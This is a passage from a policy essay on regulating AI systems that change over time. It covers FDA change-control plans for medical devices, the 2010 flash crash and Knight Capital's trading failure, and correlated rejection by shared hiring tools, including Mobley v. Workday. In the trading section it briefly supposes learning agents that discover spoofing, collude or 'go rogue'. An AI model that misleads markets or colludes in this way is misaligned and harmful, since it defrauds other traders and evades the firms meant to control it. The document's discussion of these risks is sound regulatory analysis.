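- **Lucky passes.** If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of looking better in a test, a maker that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance of at least one lucky pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it tests them all on the same patients, the developers may also learn what those patients' photographs look like. The guidance asks how makers will guard against this.

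### Performance after clearance

Few makers seem to have used the plans at first. By the end of 2024, about 53 devices had a plan, but only 15 of these were among the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised. That count may be too low, because the FDA wrote that December that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed involved machine learning. The number of authorised AI devices has since grown to 1,451, including 295 authorised in 2025, according to a vendor's press release, Grayde ai's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026).

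There is little public evidence on how these devices perform in ordinary use. One of the better tests, published in *Diabetes Care* in 2021, covered retinal screening. Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven algorithms, one of which had FDA authorisation, on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from about 51% to 86% and specificity from about 60% to 84%. The researchers included images of any quality, which made the test harder than a typical trial but closer to clinical practice. The results show that performance differs between products, and probably between trials and practice, but they don't show that any algorithm got worse over time.

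The clearest example of performance declining over time comes from a hospital tool that the FDA had not cleared. A University of Michigan hospital used a model that warned staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital had to switch it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

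A study in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 looked at 950 AI devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed some existing faults, and that retraining is not the main reason for recalls. Customers often keep a recalled device while the company fixes its software.

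But recalls would probably miss a slow decline in a model's performance. If a screening model overlooks someone's eye disease, that person goes home reassured, and a doctor who finds the damage two years later has little reason to suspect the software. Some of these errors don't count as adverse events that a maker must report, and the 2024 guidance calls for makers to explain how they will track them.

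A change control plan only partly solves this. It sets out how the maker tests a version before release, and it can include monitoring afterwards, but it authorises only changes to the device. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory consultant, points out that the FDA's quality rules tie new testing after release to design changes, but performance can drift without one. The model may be wrong more often after a clinic buys different cameras or starts to see older patients, even though nobody has changed the design.

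### Changes that nobody can list

A plan also requires the maker to know roughly what it will change. That is feasible for the retinal model, which does one job and has two main measures of success, but much harder for a device built on a general-purpose model, which might explain a diagnosis, answer a worried patient and suggest a dose in a single conversation.

The FDA discussed these devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), a discussion paper that changes no policy. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Hall Render, the agency thinks plans may help with some changes but that other changes may be hard to specify fully in advance. A maker can change the model, its instructions, the documents it consults or the filters around it, and any of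 these changes may affect answers to questions that no one has tested.

The change may not come from the device's maker. If a company rents its model from an AI developer, the developer can update the model for all its customers overnight. The company can ask for notice or for the right to stay on an old version, but developers eventually retire old versions. If several devices use the same model, a bad update can make them all fail at once. Device law has long dealt with suppliers, but an AI developer can change devices that patients already have, which a supplier of pacemaker batteries can't do.

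The FDA still holds the device maker responsible. As Covington notes, the maker must evaluate the finished device and can't rely on the general-purpose model's record. The agency suggests that AI developers could voluntarily give it confidential files covering known weaknesses in their models and commitments about updates. Device makers could cite these files, so the FDA wouldn't have to review the same model for every device. But because submission would be voluntary, the developers who most need to disclose something may be the least willing to take part.

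Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for handling changes after sale, which range from the maker keeping its own records to the FDA giving permission first. After an update, the maker could repeat the tests that the device passed before sale. The agency compares this to how the medical profession assesses doctors, who take exams, practise under supervision and face later checks. The comparison is good because doctors also change after they qualify, and they don't need a new licence each time they learn something. But, as with loan officers, one doctor's bad habits affect fewer people than a bad update does.

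The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that no one could predict. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, has an interest in lighter requirements before sale, but it is right about the limits of those studies. Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will make this trade, because it has offered similar ones before and been reluctant to follow through, and she thinks the monitoring may require new legal powers.

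Monitoring can reasonably replace earlier tests if errors show up quickly and do little damage before they're found. An app that words its advice badly might meet those conditions, but a device that sets insulin doses wouldn't. Neither would a screening tool whose mistakes take years to surface, unless clinicians regularly checked a sample of its results.

There is little experience with regulated medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses it "in a regulated way", whereas Innolitics cites a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may be compatible, because Innolitics says UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol sits underneath. That design also keeps the medical part of the device stable enough to review in the traditional way.

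The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA took more than five years to get from its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on change control plans. The same pace would put final guidance on generative devices in 2032.

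## Automated trading and the speed of losses

The FDA can spend months reviewing a change to a screening model, partly because such a model does its damage slowly. In a stock market, a faulty program can do most of its damage before anyone knows which program is at fault. Market regulators therefore had to deal with rapid damage long before most other regulators did, and it came mostly from ordinary hand-written code.

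Market law has long relied on technology-neutral bans on fraud and manipulation, which let firms trade however they like as long as they don't cheat. Investigators collect the trading records afterwards, work out who did what, and seek a penalty. The threat of a penalty deters people who are thinking of cheating, but it does much less to stop a well-meaning firm's software from sending millions of bad orders in an hour.

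### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss to close down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated the crash, which had lasted minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their final findings to September 30, almost five months later.

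The staffs found that prices were already falling when an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The firm was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", and finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

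Volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. Something like this happened in one 14-second stretch, when high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start.

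The futures exchange's systems then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover. But the trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many firms had stopped trading because their systems had detected unusual prices. With few real offers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

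It is hard to say whom a conduct rule should have punished. Hedging is legal, and so is declining to buy. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". American prosecutors did charge a London trader, Navinder Sarao, in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash. He later pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, or misleading others by placing orders that he meant to cancel. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

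### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how failing to update one server nearly destroyed the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used software that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, its staff installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. But a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

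The new code also reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. The function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so Power Peg now kept trading after an order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

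Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, or $170,000 a second. It did not build up this evenly, because it depended on prices when Knight closed the positions. At the average rate, a team that found the fault in ten minutes, which would be quick for an unfamiliar bug in a live system, would still have lost about $100 million.

Knight's staff took much longer than ten minutes. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent them 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The first email arrived an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, and more than two hours before the orders stopped. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

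An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone finding the cause. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. Many of these positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. At the average pace, a connected limit would have stopped the program in about one second.

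Knight paid a $12 million penalty, equal to about 70 seconds of its losses. SEC (2013) announced it in October 2013, more than 14 months after the event. A bigger penalty would probably have made little difference, because Knight already had a strong reason to be careful. Shavell worried that firms take too little care when they expect to escape paying for the harm they cause. Knight bore most of this loss itself, although it also moved the prices other people traded at, and it still hadn't asked a second technician to check the servers.

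### Limits, pauses and shut-off switches

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Under Rule 15c3-5, published as SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or lend their access to customers, must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to limit the risks. In particular, a broker must:

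- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones;
- review the controls every year, with the chief executive certifying that they comply.

This kind of control sits between the trading program and the exchange. It checks each order rather than the reasoning behind it, so it works equally well on hand-written code and on a model nobody understands.

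Trading pauses apply to everyone in a market rather than to one trading firm. The five-second pause of 2010 covered only futures, and exchanges had no common pause for individual shares. From June 2010, American exchanges stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Since 2013, they have instead kept trades within a band around the recent average price, and paused a stock if its price stays at the edge of the band. A separate rule halts the stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day.

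EU rules go further into how a firm develops its software. A regulation called RTS 6 requires firms to test algorithms before using them and after any material change, and to ensure their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. Firms must also have a *kill switch* that immediately withdraws all their unexecuted orders, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes in its summary of the British version. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how supervisors should apply these rules. Among other things, it says firms should set limits on a customer's whole order as well as on each small piece, because, as the Knight case showed, an abnormal total can be made up of small orders that each look normal.

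None of these rules mentions AI. The American rule covers even orders that a person types. The European rules are property-based, because they apply when a computer algorithm decides something about an order, such as its price or timing. All of the rules require a firm to have certain controls in place whether or not anything goes wrong, so they are no longer purely outcome-based. The firm chooses its own limits, but it can't comply just by promising to avoid a crash or by paying for one.

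The SEC's rule doesn't cover futures, where the 2010 crash began. The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, proposed detailed controls for automated futures trading in 2015, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. The speed of automated trading therefore led some regulators, but not all, to prescribe methods.

### Why Knight failed with the rule in force

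Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight since July 2011, more than a year before the failure. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the deadline and concluded that they were good enough. But the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the program that sent the orders broke down.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could fail in a similar way. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate, believing that the firm complied. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

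A rule that prescribes controls can therefore fail if the firm itself judges whether it has them. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since July 2011, so an inspector who tested whether the firm could exceed its capital limit could have found the problem a year before the losses. The FDA checks a device before any patient uses it, but the SEC accepted a certificate without a similar check.

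Still, Knight is poor evidence against the controls, because it didn't have them. It is also hard to know how many failures such controls have prevented, since rejected orders don't make the news.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked more than half of it. The trader overrode the warnings about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. The sales caused a brief crash in Nordic markets, and British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million two years later. The crash also prompted an EU-wide review. ESMA's briefing, which followed that review, distinguishes a *soft block*, which a trader can override, from a *hard block*, which a trader can't. It found that most firms had built controls into their trading but that these were "not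 always robust".

### Trading systems that learn

In 2025, British regulators were fairly confident that the same controls suffice when the trading program learns. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), published in August, found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined. But some firms had unsophisticated simulations, or compliance staff who knew too little about algorithms to challenge the traders. The FCA started from the firms' own assessments, and self-assessment was the weak point at Knight, though the FCA also requested data and met the firms. Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time.

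The fullest case for the existing rules came from the industry. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), argues that most AI in trading sits inside larger systems, where it might forecast a price or recommend an exchange. Limits on price, order size and total exposure lie outside the AI, so they cap the damage however strange the model's output is. The FMSB therefore sees no clear need for AI-specific rules at present.

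This argument holds for failures like Knight's. A $2 million limit would stop a neural network as quickly as it would have stopped Power Peg, and nobody would need to explain the network. The FMSB expects attempts to explain complex models to reach practical limits and would rather monitor the models' behavior. But ESMA thinks trading algorithms should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how they work. Monitoring is probably enough to stop a sudden loss, but a firm can't use it to predict how a model will behave in a market unlike any the model has encountered.

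Learning also makes it harder to decide when to test. According to ESMA, RTS 6 applies to AI even though it doesn't mention AI, and firms should consider retesting after they retrain a model. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up, a problem the FDA guards against in medical devices. If a firm retests only after changes of at least 5%, and each weekly recalibration makes the average order 3% bigger, orders will be about 43% bigger after 12 weeks without triggering a test. ESMA (2026) stated when it published the briefing that its advice isn't binding, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat AI trading as high-risk.

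Limits on individual firms offer less protection against correlated failure. Suppose 20 firms may each sell up to $50 million of shares a minute, and buyers can absorb $300 million a minute without a sharp fall in price. If similar models at all 20 firms react to the same news by selling $40 million each, they will sell $800 million in a minute without any firm exceeding its limit. The FMSB describes a related case in which two firms' learning agents stop offering to trade at the same moment. An order limit can't help there because it can't make firms place orders.

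| Failure | Limits on a firm's orders | Trading pause | Firm's kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program floods the market, as at Knight | Stop it within seconds | Helps only in stocks that move sharply | Works once someone uses it |
| Many firms sell within their limits | Little effect | Gives buyers time to return | Helps if enough sellers use it |
| Many firms stop buying, as in 2010 | No effect | Gives buyers time to return | Can make it worse by removing more buyers |
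| An agent learns to mislead other traders | Little effect if each order looks normal | Little effect | Works once someone spots the pattern |

The older conduct rules would also be harder to apply to an agent that learns to mislead others. The FMSB accepts that an agent could discover, without anyone designing it to, that placing and cancelling large orders helps it trade. American law defines spoofing partly by the intent to cancel, and it isn't clear whose intent would count. EU law has less trouble because it also bans orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. A technology-neutral rule can therefore work better for a learning system if it depends on effects rather than intent.

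Official opinion shifted during 2026. In January, MPs criticised the British authorities' "wait-and-see approach" (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). By April, the Bank of England was planning tests of whether AI systems would herd and deepen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, asked whether technology-neutral rules were still sufficient, saying "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (*Agents of change*, 2026). Seers (2026) noted that the speech followed years of insistence that existing frameworks were enough.

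Breeden was more immediately worried about AI agents in cyberattacks, and did not say that the rules had already failed. Breeden also acknowledged that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But the source for this was the FMSB's review, which drew on discussions with FMSB members, so the regulator and the industry were relying on the same evidence.

Hall warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Financial Policy Committee also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Traders thought that agents were "a long way off" from replacing them, partly because an agent might go rogue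 (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). The traders have an interest in defending their jobs, but they also know what their firms use.

Both sides could be right, since the industry is mostly describing today's systems and the Bank is worried about later ones. The FMSB concedes that highly autonomous agents would make it hard to say how to test a system, or whether its controls were "reasonably designed", the standard on which the SEC's rule depends. Testing is hard because past prices don't show how other agents would react to an agent's orders. The Bank is therefore experimenting with simulated markets, with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

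Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Such a switch should not depend on whether AI was the cause, because American regulators needed almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash. The existing 15-minute halt depends only on how far prices have fallen, so nobody has to find the cause first. But the halt wouldn't fix the AI agents, which could start selling again when the market reopened.

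## One hiring tool used by many employers

Limits on individual trading firms do little when many firms sell at once, and the law on unfair hiring has a similar gap. American courts and agencies usually check one employer at a time. If hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same software, each employer's hiring figures can look normal while the software rejects some people everywhere they apply.

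Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion or national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. An employer can break these laws without meaning to. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), applicants can challenge a neutral-looking practice that shuts out far more of one group than another. A case under Title VII has up to three steps:

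1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparity.

Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

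Federal agencies use the *four-fifths rule* to look for disparities. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if it is unlikely to be due to chance. If an employer interviews 50% of white applicants for a job and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7.

These rules are technology-neutral. Applicants have used disparate-impact doctrine against height requirements and written tests, and they don't have to explain why a test produced the disparity, so opacity is a fairly small obstacle, as it is in the chatbot lawsuits. Correlated failure is a bigger obstacle because the four-fifths rule compares groups and doesn't count how often the same person fails.

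### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the rejections are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, that chance is 30%.

| | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate at each employer | 30% | 30% |
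| People per million who fail at all ten | 6 | 300,000 |

No single employer's records would show the difference. Real hiring falls somewhere between the two columns, because even separate recruiters read the same CV and tend to dislike the same things.

A shared model can also preserve a group disparity that would otherwise shrink as people apply to more employers. Suppose each of ten employers passes 70% of one group and 60% of another. The ratio is 0.86, so no employer falls below the four-fifths threshold. If the employers decided independently, more than 99.9% of each group would pass at least one of the ten screens. If they all use the same model, the figures stay at 70% and 60% no matter how many of the employers people apply to.

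These numbers are about screening, and failing a screen isn't quite the same as losing a job, because employers still have vacancies to fill. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled this with firms that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own ranking or a vendor's, which is the same for every customer. They showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they share the vendor's ranking, even if it is more accurate than their own.

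A small example shows how. Three candidates are worth 10, 4 and 2 to either of two firms. A ranking is either right or exactly backwards. The vendor's is right 90% of the time and each firm's own is right 85% of the time, independently. The firms hire one person each, in random order:

| Who uses the vendor | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.66 |
| One firm | 6.92 for that firm, 6.52 for the other |
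| Both firms | 6.60 |

Each firm does better by switching to the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does, but if both switch, both do worse than if neither had. When the shared ranking is backwards, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, and neither hires the best candidate. A separate recruiter would probably have spotted that person.

In this model, a shared tool changes who gets hired but not how many people are hired, so the table above does not show that the tool puts 300,000 people out of work. For this reason, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on which candidates get jobs. The person the tool ranks last still has reason for concern, because they may be ranked last again in the next round of hiring.

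### Whether the same people really fail

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. It compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the systems erred independently. Sharing training data reliably made these repeated failures more common, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general-purpose model and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it.

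The best evidence from real hiring concerns pymetrics, a vendor that asks applicants to play online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, then used the model to recommend or reject applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from late 2018 through 2022.

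Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold in American guidelines. But the guidelines apply that threshold to each job separately, and 10.6% of the jobs with enough data fell below it for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Pooling can hide these disparities because disparities in different jobs cancel out, as they would if a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. A ratio below four-fifths doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may be able to justify using the tool.

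The researchers then counted people who were not recommended for any job they applied for. Among those who applied for ten jobs, the rate was 4%. It would have been about 0.02% if ten employers had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%. This comparison is rough because people chose different jobs, but the observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which accounts for those choices. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them in later applications.

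One objection is that people who keep failing keep applying, so a group with ten applications each will contain unusually many failures. The researchers largely avoided this problem by running 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the researchers sampled only jobs that similar applicants had tried, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

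It is harder to say that software caused the extra failures. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejection in that experiment was no more common than expected by chance. But those researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, which gave recruiters little to agree on. Real applicants vary more, so human recruiters might also have rejected some of them repeatedly. The pymetrics records contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well.

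Using different vendors also might not give applicants a fresh chance if those vendors rely on similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

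Newer tests suggest that how often models make the same errors depends a lot on whether they must choose a candidate. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when three leading models from 2025 had to choose, their errors agreed more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the models could decline to choose, agreement was below chance. An employer could therefore reduce shared errors by letting its tool pass uncertain cases to a person.

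*Monocultural Biases* (2026) measured how often most models in a set marked down the same altered application. These shared markdowns were more common and less evenly spread across demographic groups after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Employers mostly use post-trained models, so the results after post-training are more relevant.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

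Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every application had failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley could have sued the employers one by one, but he would have needed figures from each of them. Suing Workday, the software vendor, raised a different problem, because the statutes cover employers and Workday wasn't the one hiring. Its lawyers argued that the law didn't cover software vendors.

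Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. She held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, and that it makes no difference whether the agent is a person or a program. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) distinguishes this from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40, since the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

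Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they wouldn't have discriminated intentionally. If the vendor weren't covered either, nobody would be liable. She saw no need to wait for new legislation, because existing law already covered employers' agents.

This is a very good example of a neutral rule working. Congress wrote the definition long before anyone sold such software, and it fits. But the ruling was only a first step. Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims because, at that stage, she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose and held that the company wasn't an employment agency.

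The statistical reasoning is weaker than the legal reasoning. Lin compared Mobley's hundred rejections to a hundred similar applicants all failing at one employer. But if a shared tool gives one person the same low score each time, a hundred rejections provide little more information than the first. They may show that something in his file lowers his score, but not that it is his race, age or disability.

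Chance alone would also produce some very long runs of rejections. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) relays testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offer. Mobley complains of failing at the first screen, which should happen less often than missing out on an offer, but he will need figures for whole groups.

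A shared tool makes it easier to bring many claims together. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective action on the age claim. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she treated Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". She reasoned that whether it disadvantaged older people could be decided once for all applicants, whatever their qualifications and however much weight each employer gave the result. Workday had suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if proven, was no reason to keep the victims uninformed.

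More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday lost several further arguments in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that federal age law lets job applicants, and not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the other way.
- In June, she let claims under California law proceed for applicants outside the state, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) carries Workday's response that its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.
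- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page records.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of classes that could include millions of people. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It said the case involved three different features, built by two companies on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also said the plaintiffs' expert had no age data and gave no opinion on causation. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same silence and rejection from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't, which is especially awkward for the plaintiffs.

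If that is correct, much of what the applicants blame on AI may be ordinary rejection. The question remains open, because people's accounts of their own applications aren't a random sample, and a tool could still lower older applicants' chances. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

The plaintiffs can't expect much help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, backed Mobley's theory in 2024. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though the order doesn't stop private lawsuits.

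### Rejection that has nothing to do with a protected group

Even if Mobley's lawyers win everything they have asked for, an applicant whom the same tool rejects a hundred times because of how cautiously they play a game would still have no discrimination claim if that caution has nothing to do with race, sex, age or disability. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) identified this limit early. AI can sort people into new categories that match no protected characteristic, and most discrimination statutes then don't apply, however unfair the result.

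Sometimes the category does match one that the law protects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes Kyle Behm, who kept being turned down for jobs and learned that the firms were using the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently picked up on his mental health condition, which disability law can cover. But an applicant first has to discover the connection, which the rejections don't reveal.

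Whether the law should protect the cautious game player seems to depend partly on how accurate the hiring tool is. An employer may normally reject people for silly reasons, and a thousand employers may do so separately. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that scale changes the moral question, because an arbitrary rule is a nuisance when it denies someone one job but can keep that person out of work when it is used everywhere. Their argument seems right for arbitrary rules but has less force when the tool is accurate, since a person who can't drive should expect every bus company to turn them down for a driving job. The hard cases involve tools that are somewhat better than chance but that employers treat as if they were much better.

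Another neutral law may fit the problem better. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to see and dispute reports that outside companies compile about them for lenders and employers, whether or not discrimination is involved. Applicants who sued the hiring software company Eightfold in January 2026 argued that its scores count as such reports. The right to dispute errors wouldn't help someone whose data is correct but who got a low score by bad luck, though that person would at least learn that the score exists.

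### What New York City and Colorado added

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first American law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

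The audit was a new requirement, because disparate-impact law doesn't require such a test in advance. But it covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so it would not have tested for the age and disability discrimination that Mobley alleged. The audit law also sets no passing score, so an employer that publishes a ratio showing a severe disparity has still complied.

The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to combine them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can hide the disparities they found. Pooling the pymetrics data would have produced a reassuring 0.90. The audit also doesn't count people who fail at several employers.

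Few employers seem to have complied. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found 18 audit reports. That doesn't prove the other 373 broke the law, because outsiders couldn't tell which of them used a covered tool. A New York State comptroller's audit in December 2025 gave stronger evidence of noncompliance. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

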